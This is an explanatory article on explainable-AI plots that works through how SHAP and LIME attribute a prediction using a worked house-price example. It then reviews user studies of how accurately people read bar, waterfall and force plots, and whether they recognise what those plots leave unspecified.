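# Do people understand explanation plots? User comprehension studies of explainable AI and the limits of small samples

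## What explanation plots show and what counts as understanding one

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning that aims to show why a model gives the outputs it does. A machine-learning model is a rule for turning inputs into an output, which a computer fits to past examples. For example, a model fitted to records of houses and their sale prices can estimate a new house's price from its size, age and location. Each input is called a feature, and the output for one house is called a prediction. Other models predict a probability or a category, such as whether a loan applicant gets the loan.

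Some models are simple enough to read directly. A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so the list of weights is the whole model. Many of the more accurate models combine hundreds of decision trees or millions of numerical weights, and a printout of those would explain very little. Explanation methods therefore produce something shorter, usually one number per feature, and chart the numbers in an explanation plot. A local explanation covers one prediction, and a global explanation covers the model's overall behaviour.

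The number on the chart is usually called feature importance, or how much a feature counted. The meaning of "counted" depends on the method, and the two best-known local methods, SHAP and LIME, can give quite different numbers for the same prediction.

### How SHAP divides up a prediction

Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP starts from the base value, the model's average prediction over a set of background data. The prediction for any one house usually differs from that average, and SHAP divides the difference among the features. Each feature's share is its SHAP value.

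According to the history in *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*, Lloyd Shapley published the rule for dividing in 1953 as a way to split the proceeds of a cooperative game among the players, and Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied it to machine learning in 2010. In machine learning, the features take the place of the players.

A model might predict a house's price from two features, size and age. For one house, the expected price is 200 thousand when neither feature is known, 230 thousand when only size is known, 190 thousand when only age is known, and 230 thousand when both are known. The last figure is the model's prediction, which is 30 thousand above the base value of 200 thousand. The contribution credited to size depends on which feature is added first. It is 30 thousand if size is added first and 40 thousand if age is.

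| Order | Size adds | Age adds |
|---|---|---|
| Size, then age | 230 − 200 = +30 | 230 − 230 = 0 |
| Age, then size | 230 − 190 = +40 | 190 − 200 = −10 |
| Average of the two orders | +35 | −5 |

Neither order is preferable, so Shapley's rule averages each feature's contribution over both. Size gets +35, age gets −5, and 200 + 35 − 5 = 230.

The general formula does the same thing for any number of features:

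$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *F* is the full set of features, *S* runs over every group of features that excludes feature *i*, and *v(S)* is the expected prediction given the features in *S*. The term in square brackets is the change in the expected prediction when feature *i* is added to *S*. The fraction in front is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. With two features, *S* can be either the empty group or the group containing the other feature, and each has a weight of one half, which gives the table above. With twelve features there are 4,096 groups to evaluate, so SHAP software relies on sampling or on shortcuts for particular types of model.

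The base value and the SHAP values always sum to the prediction, a property called additivity. Lundberg and Lee, who call it local accuracy, proved that among methods that give each feature one number and add the numbers up, only Shapley's rule combines this property with two others. The first is that a missing feature gets zero. The second is that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, regardless of the other features, its value does not fall. Lundberg and Lee also reported user studies in which SHAP values matched human intuition better than rival methods did. But people can agree with a way of splitting credit without being able to read a chart of it, and the theorem doesn't show that they can do either.

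To calculate *v(S)* when only the age is known, we have to account for the missing size. One option is to average over the sizes of houses of that age. The other is to average over the sizes of all houses, as if size and age were unrelated. Chen, Janizek and colleagues argued in 2020 that the choice depends on whether the application needs an explanation that is "true to the data" (the first option) or "true to the model" (the second).

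Two quite different models can produce the four numbers in the example. Suppose every house is either large or small and either new or old, and this one is large and old.

| House | Interaction model | Size-only model |
|---|---|---|
| Large, new | 230 | 230 |
| Large, old (the example) | 230 | 230 |
| Small, new | 190 | 170 |
| Small, old | 150 | 170 |

In the interaction model, age affects the price of small houses but not large ones. If all four kinds of house are equally common, the average price is 200, the average for large houses is 230 and the average for old houses is 190, as required. The size-only model produces the same averages if half of all houses are large but only a third of old ones are, because old houses are then more likely to be small. Under the "true to the data" option, age receives −5 even though the size-only model does not use it. Under the "true to the model" option,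 age would receive zero and size +30.

### What LIME computes instead

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME a year before SHAP appeared. LIME describes how the model behaves in the neighbourhood of one case. It first generates many variants of the case, for a text by deleting some of the words, and runs each variant through the model. It then weights each variant by its closeness to the original and fits a small linear model to the weighted results. The weights of that small model become the bars on the chart. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

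$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

where *f* is the original model, the first term measures how badly *g* imitates *f* near the case *x*, with closeness given by $\pi_x$, and the second term penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues kept *g* simple by capping the number of features it may use. Their introductory illustration is a patient whom a model diagnoses with flu: the explanation lists sneezing and headache as counting towards the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as counting against it.

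For the large, old house and the interaction model, LIME's result depends on how wide a neighbourhood it uses. If only the closest variants carry much weight, the fit gives size +80 and age 0, because making the house small lowers its price by 80 and making it new changes nothing. If all four kinds of house weigh the same, the fit gives size +60 and age −20. SHAP gave +35 and −5. All these calculations are correct, but they measure different things. LIME's +80 is the drop in price if the house were small, while SHAP's +35 is a share of the price difference from the average house.

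LIME's weights need not add up to the prediction either. In the equal-weight version, the fitted straight line gives a value of 220 for the house, while the model predicts 230. Lundberg and Lee attributed this to LIME's rule-of-thumb weighting and showed that, with one particular weighting, LIME's regression computes SHAP values.

Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, contrast SHAP and LIME using three properties: additivity; proportionality, which lets a reader work out the prediction from the importance values; and actionability, which means that a small change to an important feature will change the model's output. On their account, SHAP is proportional and LIME is not, but SHAP values do not always support conclusions about small changes, whereas LIME values do. Ribeiro and colleagues themselves warned, however,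 that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model bends sharply even close to the case. LIME charts for tabular data also tend to group a feature's values into ranges, as Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) point out in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, so a bar may describe being between 30 and 40 years old but not the difference between 33 and 34.

### One result in three charts

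The SHAP result for the example house, +35 and −5 on a base value of 200, can appear as a bar chart, a waterfall plot or a force plot.

The bar chart has a vertical zero line and one row per feature. The bar for size extends right to +35, and the bar for age extends left to −5. The bars do not show the 200 or the 230.

A waterfall plot lays the same bars end to end on a price axis. SHAP's documentation page *waterfall plot* describes reading the plot from bottom to top, starting at the base value, moving right with each red bar and left with each blue one, and ending at the prediction. The software puts the features with the longest bars at the top. For the example house, a short blue bar for age runs from 200 back to 195, and above it a long red bar for size runs from 195 to 230. SHAP shows at most ten rows by default, and if there are more features, it combines those with the shortest bars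 in one row at the bottom.

A force plot shows everything in one horizontal strip. In the layout Kaufman and colleagues describe, positive contributions sit to the left of the prediction and negative ones to the right, with the larger ones closer to the middle. For the example house, a red section for size covers 195 to 230 and a blue section for age covers 230 to 235, so they meet at the prediction, 230. A separate mark shows the base value, 200, which falls partway along the red section. To see why the prediction is 30 above the base value, the reader has to subtract the length of the blue section from the length of the red one. Positive contributions are on the left and point right in the force plot, but they are on the right in the bar chart. Collaris and colleagues list this among the counterintuitive choices in the standard designs.

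A plot's units can also make it hard to understand, a problem the house example avoids. According to the SHAP documentation, the waterfall's axis for one popular family of classifiers is by default in log-odds, a transformed scale for probabilities on which zero corresponds to 50%. A bar of length 1 moves the probability a lot when it starts near 50% and hardly at all when it starts near 99%. The bars still add up, but most people would have to convert the total to a probability to understand it.

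### Charts of many predictions

The SHAP summary plot, or beeswarm plot, is a global plot with a row for each feature and a dot in each row for every case in the data. According to SHAP's *beeswarm plot*, a dot's horizontal position is the feature's SHAP value for that case, its colour shows the feature's own value, and dots pile up where many cases have similar SHAP values. In the documentation's example, a model of who earns over $50,000 a year, age has the largest effect on average, and young people (blue dots) have a lower predicted chance of earning that much. A simpler global chart has one bar per feature, showing the average size of its SHAP values regardless of sign.

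Permutation importance is another global measure, but it doesn't use Shapley's formula. Scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance* describes how the software shuffles one feature's values among the cases and records how far the model's score falls. The score compares predictions with true outcomes, so permutation importance measures how much the model's accuracy depends on a feature, whereas a SHAP value measures a feature's contribution to a prediction, whether or not that prediction is accurate. Shuffling age doesn't change the size-only model's predictions, so age has zero permutation importance in that model.

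A third group of plots shows how the model's output changes with a feature. A ceteris-paribus profile plots the output for one case as one feature varies along the horizontal axis and the others stay fixed. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot overlays these curves for many cases, and a partial dependence plot shows their average. In the interaction model, the ICE curve for a large house stays at 230 whether the house is new or old, and the curve for a small house drops from 190 to 150. The partial dependence curve drops from 210 to 190, which doesn't match the curve for any house in the data.

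Generalized additive models (GAMs) are designed to be plotted. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) describes them as sums of components, each a function of a single feature. A component can curve as much as needed to fit the data, but because it depends on only one feature, a single curve shows it completely. The curves of a GAM are therefore the model itself, whereas SHAP and LIME plots summarize a separate model. However, a plain GAM cannot represent the interaction model above, in which the effect of age depends on size.

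### What a correct reader may conclude

A reader of the SHAP plot for the example house can conclude that size affected the predicted price more than age did, that size raised the price and age lowered it, and that the two contributions together account for the whole gap between 200 and 230. Rank, sign and total are the plot's explicated information, meaning the information it shows directly.

Even the rank, sign and total of the bars have limits. The rank applies only to this house. As Ribeiro and colleagues noted, a feature that matters locally may not matter globally, and vice versa. The sign is relative to the base value, which depends on the background data. If those data contained only large houses, the base value would be 230 and both bars would be zero. The base value and all the bars add up to the prediction, but a partial sum need not equal the expected price given only those features.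 Adding the bar for size to the base value gives 235, while the expected price knowing only the size is 230. Similarly, the waterfall's halfway point is 195, while the expected price knowing only the age is 190. These intermediate steps look more meaningful than they are because each bar is an average over the orders in which features can be added.

Unspecified information is what the plot does not settle, although readers may think it does. It includes the effect of changing a feature. If the same house were new, both models would still predict 230, because age changes nothing once the size is known. A reader might wrongly infer 235 from the age bar of −5. The size bar is +35 for both models, but if the house were small, the prediction would fall by 80 (to 150) in the interaction model and by 60 (to 170) in the size-only model.

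The SHAP documentation has a waterfall plot for one person in a real dataset, in which a capital gain of $2,174 sharply lowers the predicted chance of a high income. A reader can't tell from that plot alone whether a larger gain, or none, would raise that chance. A scatter plot of many people's SHAP values shows that small gains lower the prediction more than having no gain does.

An ICE curve shows how the model's output responds to a change in a feature, but it may not show what would happen if someone changed that feature in the world, because the model has learned correlations that may not hold after an intervention. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated 10,000 software subscribers, so that they knew the true effect of every feature, and trained a model to predict who would renew. In the SHAP plots,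 reporting more bugs was associated with a higher chance of renewal. In the simulation, reporting a bug had no effect on renewal, and encountering one made renewal less likely. Customers who needed the product used it heavily, so they encountered and reported more bugs, and they also renewed. The model's features did not include customers' need for the product.

The model got discounts wrong in the opposite direction. Discounts slightly increased renewal, but the sales force in the scenario gave the biggest ones to customers who were already losing interest, so the model associated discounts with leaving. Advertising had no effect, but the model gave it a positive one because advertising was correlated with usage and recent upgrades. The model got one feature about right, the state of the regional economy, which was unrelated to the other features and to anything hidden. Dillon and colleagues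 regard that kind of independence as uncommon in practice. The example is invented, so it cannot show how large such errors usually are, but in its plots the wrong effects looked as reliable as the right one.

### Three levels of comprehension

With this in hand, "understanding an explanation plot" can mean at least three things.

The lowest level of understanding is being able to read the ranks, signs and totals off the plot. Kaufman and colleagues define comprehension in roughly this way, as understanding the model's output for a given input and the size and direction of each feature's influence. They tested it by showing people explanations of a loan model and asking whether the model would approve the applicant, which feature had the most predictive power and which factors pushed towards yes or no. Most of the nine questions that Collaris and colleagues asked about house prices also test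 plot reading: whether a feature is among the top three, whether its impact is positive, and what two features contribute together.

The next level is knowing the plot's scope, which means being able to separate what the plot explains from what it leaves unspecified. If asked what would happen to the predicted price if the house were newer, a reader at this level answers that this cannot be determined from a SHAP plot. People can read a plot well without knowing its scope. In the study by Collaris and colleagues, two of the nine questions asked what happens if a feature increases, and 91% of participants inferred a rise or a fall from the plot.

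The third level is simulation, which means predicting what the model will output for a given or changed input. Kaur and colleagues mention simulatability as one of the criteria that researchers have proposed for judging whether a model is interpretable. Of the three levels, simulation is the closest to understanding the model rather than the chart, but it may require information that the chart doesn't contain. Someone who has seen only the SHAP plot of the large, old house cannot work out whether a small, old one gets 150 or 170, however well they read the plot. They would need ICE curves or explanations of several more houses. When the chart already displays the output, as a SHAP waterfall does, people can answer "Will this model approve the loan?" by reading the chart, even though the question sounds like a test of simulation.

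A person can succeed at one level and fail at another. Someone who knows a lot about houses may simulate a price model fairly well while ignoring the plot, and a statistician may know exactly what SHAP leaves out and still misread the direction of a force plot. Researchers also disagree about which level a comprehension test should target.

All three differ from trusting the model, liking the chart or feeling that one has understood it. Across 818 participants, Kaufman and colleagues found that charts people understood better led them to trust the model less. The loan model in most of their conditions favoured men, and people who could see what it was doing noticed the bias. A researcher who used trust to measure comprehension would have ranked those charts roughly in reverse order, though the result may well be different for an unbiased model.

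Self-reported understanding is closer to actual understanding, so it is easier to mistake for it. Kaufman and colleagues asked participants separately how well they thought they had understood, and the ratings predicted tested understanding, meaning the score on questions with correct answers. However, one of the three rating questions was how likely the participant would be to use the chart to explain models to other people, which seems to measure liking at least in part. In the study by Collaris and colleagues, people who found a chart more informative also tended to score higher. But when the researchers pooled their two experiments (546 participants), those who reported more knowledge of AI rated the charts as more informative and got slightly fewer answers right.

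## Reading values, signs and totals off a plot

Waterfall and force plots add the base value and the prediction to what a bar chart shows. Collaris and colleagues ran two online experiments to test whether these additions help. They expected people to do better with the waterfall and force plots than with the bar chart, especially people with more experience of charts or AI. The results supported neither expectation, and participants made many mistakes even with the bar chart.

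### Nine questions about a house price

The researchers trained a model on 1970s Boston housing data, with twelve features such as crime rate, number of rooms and pupil-teacher ratio, and drew SHAP plots for two of the houses. They recruited people with at least a bachelor's degree through Prolific, a website for paid online research. The first experiment had 267 participants after attention checks. Each saw two of the three plot types, one per house, and answered nine questions about each plot.

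| Question | What participants had to find | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 | The most important feature | One of four statements |
| Q2 | A feature among the three most (or least) important | One of four statements |
| Q3 | Features with a positive or negative impact | Four statements, two of them correct |
| Q4 | The first, second or third most important positive or negative feature | One of four statements |
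| Q5 | Features that would raise the price if the model did not consider them | Any of four features |
| Q6 | What happens to the price if a feature increases | Rises, falls, stays the same, cannot tell |
| Q7 | The combined effect of two features | One of four price ranges |
| Q8 | The smallest set of features that would put the price above a given amount | Any of the twelve features |
| Q9 | A combination of features that would put the price above a given amount | Any of four features |

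Q1 and Q2 were meant to test basic understanding, Q3 to Q6 the sign of the contributions, and Q7 to Q9 additivity.

Collaris and colleagues analysed the answers with a logistic regression, whose coefficients are in log-odds. A log-odds value *x* converts to a success rate *p* by the formula

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

For a basic question on a bar chart, *x* is 1.94, so a typical participant succeeds about 87% of the time. In the regression, *x* is 2.18 lower for sign questions, which gives −0.24 and a success rate of about 44%. It is 1.98 lower for additivity questions, which gives −0.04 and a rate of about 49%. The same calculation gives approximate rates for the other two plots.

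| Type of question | Bar chart | Waterfall plot | Force plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 87% | 88% | 77% |
| Sign | 44% | 47% | 44% |
| Additivity | 49% | 56% | 40% |

These rates come to about 5.0 correct answers out of nine with a bar chart, 5.3 with a waterfall plot and 4.5 with a force plot.

The waterfall plot's lead on additivity was not statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily produce a gap of that size. This is surprising, since the bars are laid end to end to show that they add up. Collaris and colleagues suggest that the extra information may add as much mental effort as it saves. However, the waterfall plot did slightly better than the bar chart on sign and additivity when it was the second plot a participant saw.

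The force plot's ten-point deficit on basic questions was significant. Participants also took longer to answer those questions with a force plot and rated it as less informative. But the deficit appeared mainly when participants saw the force plot first. Those who saw it second had already worked through one of the other plots, and the practice seems to have helped. The researchers also point out that the force plot runs horizontally while the other two stack their bars vertically, so the layout may have caused the deficit, rather than the idea of forces pushing on a prediction.

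Accuracy varied far more between participants than between plots. Based on the regression, someone one standard deviation below average would get an estimated 27% of the additivity questions right with a bar chart, and someone one standard deviation above would get 71%.

### Why the sign and additivity scores were low

The answer formats make it unsafe to conclude from the table that people can rank bars but can't tell a positive bar from a negative one. A guesser has a 25% chance of being right on Q1 and Q2. On Q5, people could tick any combination of four features, which allows 15 answers, and on Q8, with twelve features, there are 4,095. One wrong tick made the whole answer wrong. Q4 also requires the reader to combine sign with rank, so it is harder than saying which way a bar points.

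Participants did especially badly on Q6 and Q8. On Q6, 91% inferred a rise or a fall from the plot, but the correct answer was "cannot tell". Collaris and colleagues suspect that they relied on common sense, for example that more crime must mean cheaper houses. The paper's discussion treats Q5 and Q6 as if both had this wording, but the appendix words Q5 differently, as shown above. At most 9% of participants can have got Q6 right, so the other three sign questions must have averaged between 55% and 60% with a bar chart. That is better than the 44% average for all four, but still poor for graduates reading a chart that shows the answers.

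The researchers attribute the low score on Q8 to the number of options and to the requirement that the set be minimal, which many participants may have overlooked. They rechecked the answers by hand and found that 52% would have been correct without that requirement, about the same as for the other additivity questions. Leaving out both Q6 and Q8 did not substantially change the comparison between plots.

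The answers scored as correct on Q5, Q8 and Q9 also depend on a slight misreading of SHAP. These questions treat a partial sum of the bars as the price the model would give if it considered only some of the features, which SHAP does not guarantee. In the earlier two-feature example, age had a bar of −5, yet leaving age out would not have raised the price at all. A participant who knew this would have had to guess what the researchers meant, though few can have known it.

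### Experience with charts and AI

Before the quiz, participants rated their familiarity with charts, how much they enjoyed demanding thought and their knowledge of AI. Scores varied widely, but familiarity with charts made no clear difference to them, either overall or with any particular plot. The researchers measured this familiarity by asking how strongly participants agreed with statements such as that they had graphed a lot of data in the past. People who often make charts may not be better at reading unfamiliar ones, so a test of chart reading might have given a different result.

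How much people enjoy demanding thinking had small and inconsistent effects. Those who scored high on this trait did somewhat better on additivity questions with bar charts, but not with waterfall plots.

Knowledge of AI had no detectable effect on scores in the first experiment. In the pooled data, scores fell by about 2.3 percentage points for each extra unit of self-reported knowledge, or roughly a fifth of a question out of nine. This small drop combined two opposing effects. More knowledgeable participants found the plots more informative, which went with slightly better scores, but among people who found the plots equally informative, the more knowledgeable did worse. Overconfidence or well-founded hesitation over questions like Q5 could explain this, but the study tested neither explanation.

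### Redesigning the waterfall and force plots

Some of the errors might have come from oddities in the standard SHAP designs. Collaris and colleagues therefore changed two of the plots for their second experiment, which had 279 new participants. The waterfall plot now read from top to bottom, and the force plot showed positive contributions on the right. The bar chart and the questions stayed the same.

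The new designs brought no notable improvement. The force plot's deficit on basic questions shrank, but the coefficients suggest that this was because people did worse with the bar chart. In the regression on both experiments, *x* is 0.46 lower in the follow-up for basic questions on a bar chart. For the force plot, a further term of +0.49 cancels the drop, although that term was not statistically significant. Applying these figures to the rates from the first experiment gives about 81% for the bar chart and leaves the force plot at 77%. The bar chart had not been redesigned, so the likely causes of its decline are a different sample of people and chance.

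Collaris and colleagues conclude that the force plot was consistently worse and advise against using it for local explanations. The second experiment supports that advice less strongly than the first. They tentatively prefer bar charts to waterfall plots because the two did about equally well and the bar chart is simpler.

### Comparing one plot with another

In these experiments, participants answered questions about one plot at a time. People who use explanation plots often look at several, and an earlier study found that this causes other problems. Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023), in *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, recruited 46 people with experience in machine learning or data science, 34 of whom had never used an explainable AI method. They gave LIME plots to 24 participants and SHAP plots to the other 22.

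The study used the same Boston data, but with five features and with prices grouped into low, medium and high. The researchers renamed the features F1 to F5 because people in a trial run had relied on their existing beliefs about factors such as crime rates instead of reading the plot. The anonymous labels prevented this but made the task less like ordinary use. Collaris and colleagues later suspected that the same habit was behind the answers to Q6.

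Each participant studied the plots for three low-price apartments and then answered four questions about each of two new ones. The questions included which two features most influenced the low-price prediction and how the value of F1 affected the probability of that prediction. Participants therefore had to apply what they had read to a similar case, not just read a value off a chart. In later tasks they also tried to predict the model's output. A correct answer earned two points, a wrong answer lost one, and "I do not know" scored zero.

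The SHAP group averaged 13.73 points and the LIME group 11.42, out of a maximum of 20 if the two features in the first question were scored separately. The difference was not statistically significant, but the groups were so small that the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

In the study by Jalali and colleagues, the model was confident that the first of the two new apartments was low-price and less sure about the second. SHAP users averaged 8.18 points on the first and 5.55 on the second, whereas LIME users' scores did not change significantly (5.42 and 6.0). The researchers concluded that SHAP plots are harder to understand when a prediction is close to the boundary between two classes. But they used only one apartment of each kind, so something else about the second apartment may have caused the drop. Participants' own impressions of difficulty were also unreliable.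 Of the 20 asked, 15 said the first apartment was harder, but none of those 15 answered the questions about the second correctly.

The interviews showed more about why participants were confused than the scores did. LIME confused them because of how it groups a feature's values into ranges. One low-price apartment might have a bar labelled "F1 between 0.26 and 0.36" and another a bar labelled "F1 below 0.26". Participants could not see why the range changed when the prediction was the same, or why two apartments in different classes might have the same range. A LIME plot could also show that a feature made the predicted class less likely without showing which other class became more likely. The SHAP plots did show this, with separate contributions to each class, but eight SHAP users found them very confusing, and one complained of too many bars and numbers.

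All eight also said the changing scales had misled them. When every contribution to a prediction was small, SHAP still drew long bars, so a bar for 0.02 in one plot could be as long as a bar for 0.30 in another. Someone who compared the lengths without checking the axes would think the two features mattered equally. A quiz about a single plot, like the one Collaris and colleagues gave, cannot detect this error. Jalali and colleagues recommend fixed scales, which would solve the problem but make small contributions hard to see.

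In this study, more experienced participants did better with SHAP, but less experienced participants did better with LIME. People who took longer over the LIME questions also tended to score higher. The groups are too small for firm conclusions. Still, together with the slightly negative effect of AI knowledge in the much larger sample of Collaris and colleagues, these results give no reason to assume that technical people read these plots reliably.

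### Picking out the features in an explanation

Delaunay (2024), in *Explainability for Machine Learning Models*, found that lay people often failed to find which features an explanation mentioned, which sounds easier than ranking them or adding them up.

The experiment had 280 participants, recruited through Prolific. Half judged four people's risk of obesity, and half judged four defendants' risk of reoffending. They then saw a model's prediction and, except in the control groups, an explanation of it. They went through the full list of features and ticked the ones they thought the model had used.

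Delaunay compared three kinds of explanation. The first was feature attribution, a list of each feature's contribution to the prediction, computed with SHAP. The second was a rule, for example that the model predicts "obese" with 90% confidence for people aged 23 to 26 who have a family history of obesity and do no physical activity. The third was a counterfactual, a set of changes to the person's features that would have changed the prediction. Each kind came as either a bar chart or bulleted text, with 20 participants for each combination of explanation, format and topic.

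Delaunay scored the ticks on precision and recall. Precision is the share of ticked features that were in the explanation, and recall is the share of the explanation's features that the participant ticked. If an explanation contains two features and a participant ticks three, including only one of those two, precision is 1/3 and recall is 1/2.

Median precision was 0.9 with rules on the obesity task. It was a little above 0.5 with feature attribution on both tasks, so a typical participant's list had nearly as many features from outside the explanation as from inside it. It was about 0.3 with counterfactuals, no better than in the control group, which had no explanation. Delaunay suggests some participants distrusted the explanation and ticked the features they thought important, while others assumed the model must be more complicated than the explanation.

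The second assumption may well have been correct. The attribution charts grouped small contributions into a bar labelled "Other features", and a counterfactual names only the features that would have to change. A participant who ticked an extra feature could therefore be right about the model and still lose precision. As Delaunay notes, readers of a counterfactual could not tell whether other features had affected the prediction. Low precision in this experiment thus reflects doubt about what an explanation covers as well as trouble reading it, so recall is the better measure of reading.

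In the obesity task, recall was higher with text than with charts for feature attribution and rules, but higher with charts for counterfactuals. This interaction between explanation type and format was statistically significant for obesity but not for reoffending, where the model had 8 features instead of 15. Delaunay cautions that the study tried only one chart design for rules and counterfactuals. The result is a reason to test a written list alongside any explanation plot, but it doesn't establish that text is better.

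Delaunay found no correlation between participants' self-reported understanding and either their precision or their recall. On the obesity task, a quarter of the control group rated their understanding at about 4 or higher on a five-point scale, and some of these participants did not seem to notice that they had received no explanation.

### Six displays of the same loan decisions

In a larger comparison of display types, Kaufman and colleagues (2026) gave 438 people, mostly non-experts, seven scenarios in which a model approved or refused a loan. Each person saw only one of six displays. The model used five features: age, education, occupation, weekly working hours and sex.

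The six displays included the two SHAP plots and LIME's bar chart. ELI5, a software package, lists contributions as numbers in a table with coloured rows. Anchors gives a rule under which the model consistently makes the same prediction. The sixth display was a set of ceteris-paribus profiles, with one curve or small bar chart for each feature. For each applicant, the researchers used the same contributions and order of importance in all six displays, with SHAP's order as the default. Their results for "LIME" therefore apply to the design of its chart, not to how it computes weights.

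| Display | How it presents contributions | Mean comprehension score |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Bars to the left and right, with a table and the class probabilities | 41.2 |
| SHAP waterfall plot | Bars laid end to end | 39.7 |
| SHAP force plot | Sections of one strip | 38.7 |
| ELI5 | Numbers in coloured rows | 36.3 |
| Ceteris-paribus profiles | Only indirectly, through the shape of each curve | 23.9 |
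| Anchors | Only indirectly, through a rule | 23.0 |

The score is the total number of correct answers to the comprehension questions. The maximum was presumably eight, because one of the seven scenarios showed two applicants side by side. LIME users scored 7.73 on the question about the model's decision, which would mean almost everyone read the decision correctly. They scored 5.70 on the question about the most important feature, or about 71% of that maximum. That is lower than the 87% on basic questions in the house-price study, even though this model had fewer than half as many features.

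The force plot scored within a point of the waterfall plot, a much smaller gap than in the first experiment by Collaris and colleagues. The number of features may be the reason, since a strip with five sections has room for every label but one with twelve gets crowded. No study has compared the two plots with different numbers of features in the same experiment, so this is only a guess. The ELI5 table also scored slightly below the bar-based displays. This seems at odds with the advantage Delaunay found for text, though a table of numbers is not much like a bulleted list of sentences.

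Some participants in the loan study found it counterintuitive that SHAP uses red for positive contributions and blue for negative ones. Whether positive contributions appear on the left or right seems to matter less. LIME's display put them on the left, against convention, and still had the highest score, and moving them to the right in the redesigned force plot brought no clear gain.

The largest gap in the table, by far, is between the four displays that give each feature's contribution and the two that leave readers to infer it. Kaufman and colleagues tested this directly by adding the contributions to the ceteris-paribus profiles as numbers that appeared when a participant hovered over a curve. Scores rose by 0.68 standard deviations, usually considered a medium effect. The two versions were otherwise identical, so the added numbers must have caused the improvement. This is unsurprising,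 since the questions were about contributions and the new version displayed them.

Self-reported and tested understanding were loosely correlated in this study, at 0.33, so people's ratings of their own understanding accounted for about a tenth of the variation in their scores. Delaunay had found no correlation, with far fewer people seeing each display and a different scoring method.

The low score for ceteris-paribus profiles also depends on the choice of questions. As Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge, these profiles were not designed to show feature importance, and the comparison had no questions about what they do show. For example, readers could have used the profiles to answer Q6 from the house-price quiz, which nobody can answer from a SHAP plot.

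## Inferring what the plot does not say

Most of the wrong answers to Q6 in the house-price quiz came from inferring something that a SHAP plot does not show, rather than from misreading a bar. A global importance chart can lead to the same kind of error.

Suppose a model predicts patients' risk of diabetes, and a global importance chart gives glucose 60%, body mass index (BMI) 30% and age 10%. A reader concludes that raising a particular patient's glucose would raise that patient's risk. The chart shows only that the model relies more on glucose than on BMI or age.

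The bars do not show whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction. If the model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability, the software may draw the chart from the absolute size of each weight, scaled so that the bars sum to 100%. Weights of +1.2, +0.6 and +0.2 give bars of 60%, 30% and 10%. Changing the glucose weight from +1.2 to −1.2 gives the same chart, although more glucose would then lower the predicted risk. The chart also describes the model overall and may not apply to this patient. A decision tree might use glucose only to separate people above and below a threshold, so a further rise would change nothing for someone already above it. Even if the prediction did rise, the patient's actual risk might not, just as reporting more bugs did not make the simulated software subscribers more likely to renew.

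### Two assertions about each explanation

*Can Users Correctly Interpret Machine Learning Explanations and Simultaneously Identify Their Limitations?* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) tested how often people notice that an explanation leaves a question open. The researchers recruited 200 people in the UK through Prolific, 79% of whom reported no or negligible knowledge of machine-learning algorithms. The participants read about a model that sorts people into high and low risk of a disease, using measurements such as glucose, BMI, insulin and age. About half saw explanations of a logistic regression, and the rest saw explanations of a decision tree. The researchers chose simple models so that every explanation would be exactly true of its model and a faulty explanation could not be the cause of a wrong answer.

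Each participant saw four explanations in random order. One was a global feature importance chart, which for the logistic regression used absolute weights, as in the example above. Another was a decision surface, a map of how one person's prediction changes as two features vary and the rest stay fixed. A third was a counterfactual, a sentence giving the smallest change in glucose and BMI that would reverse the prediction. The fourth was the model's own structure, either the tree diagram or the equation with a table of weights. Each explanation concerned a different disease and a different patient, so people could not carry information from one to the next.

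Participants saw two assertions with each explanation and marked each one "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". One assertion tested explicated information, so the correct answer was "true" or "false". For example, the assertion for the tree's importance chart could be that the model uses only three features and ignores insulin. The other assertion tested unspecified information, so the correct answer was always "cannot infer". For the same chart, this assertion was that increasing a person's BMI and age would increase the predicted risk of diabetes. Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100.

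| Explanation | Explicated information | Unspecified information | Unspecified assertion in the decision-tree version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% | BMI and glucose influenced this person's result most |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% | Raising BMI and age raises the predicted risk |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% | BMI and glucose influenced this person's result most |
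| Model structure | 50% | about 27% | Blood pressure had the most impact on this person's result |

The three approximate figures come from the study's regression results and the log-odds formula used for the house-price quiz. A score of 39% corresponds to log-odds of −0.45. Model structure is 0.53 lower, at −0.98, which converts to 27%. Decision surfaces are 0.16 below model structure, which gives 24%, and feature importance is 0.39 below model structure, which gives 20%. Random guessing among three answers would average 33%.

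Participants chose "cannot infer" for an average of 1.875 of their eight answers. The unspecified scores in the table add up to about 1.1 correct uses per person, so nearly 0.8 must have been on questions the explanation could answer. Participants therefore chose "cannot infer" for about 28% of the unanswerable questions and 19% of the answerable ones. They were only slightly better than chance at telling the two apart.

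Some of the wrong answers are defensible. Raising BMI and age may well raise the risk in that decision tree. A participant who knew that diabetes is more common among older and heavier people could have been right about the model, even though the chart did not establish it. The question asked for a judgement based on the explanation, but some participants probably answered from medical knowledge instead. The assertion about blood pressure is also debatable. The tree showed that raising this person's blood pressure to 130 would change the result and that raising BMI to 38 would not. This gave participants a reason to conclude that blood pressure mattered most, though other measures of "most impact" could give a different answer.

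### Confidence in the wrong answer

For all four explanation types, participants who answered the explicated questions correctly were more confident than those who didn't. But on the unspecified question about feature importance, participants who accepted or rejected the assertion were more confident than those who saw that the chart left it open.

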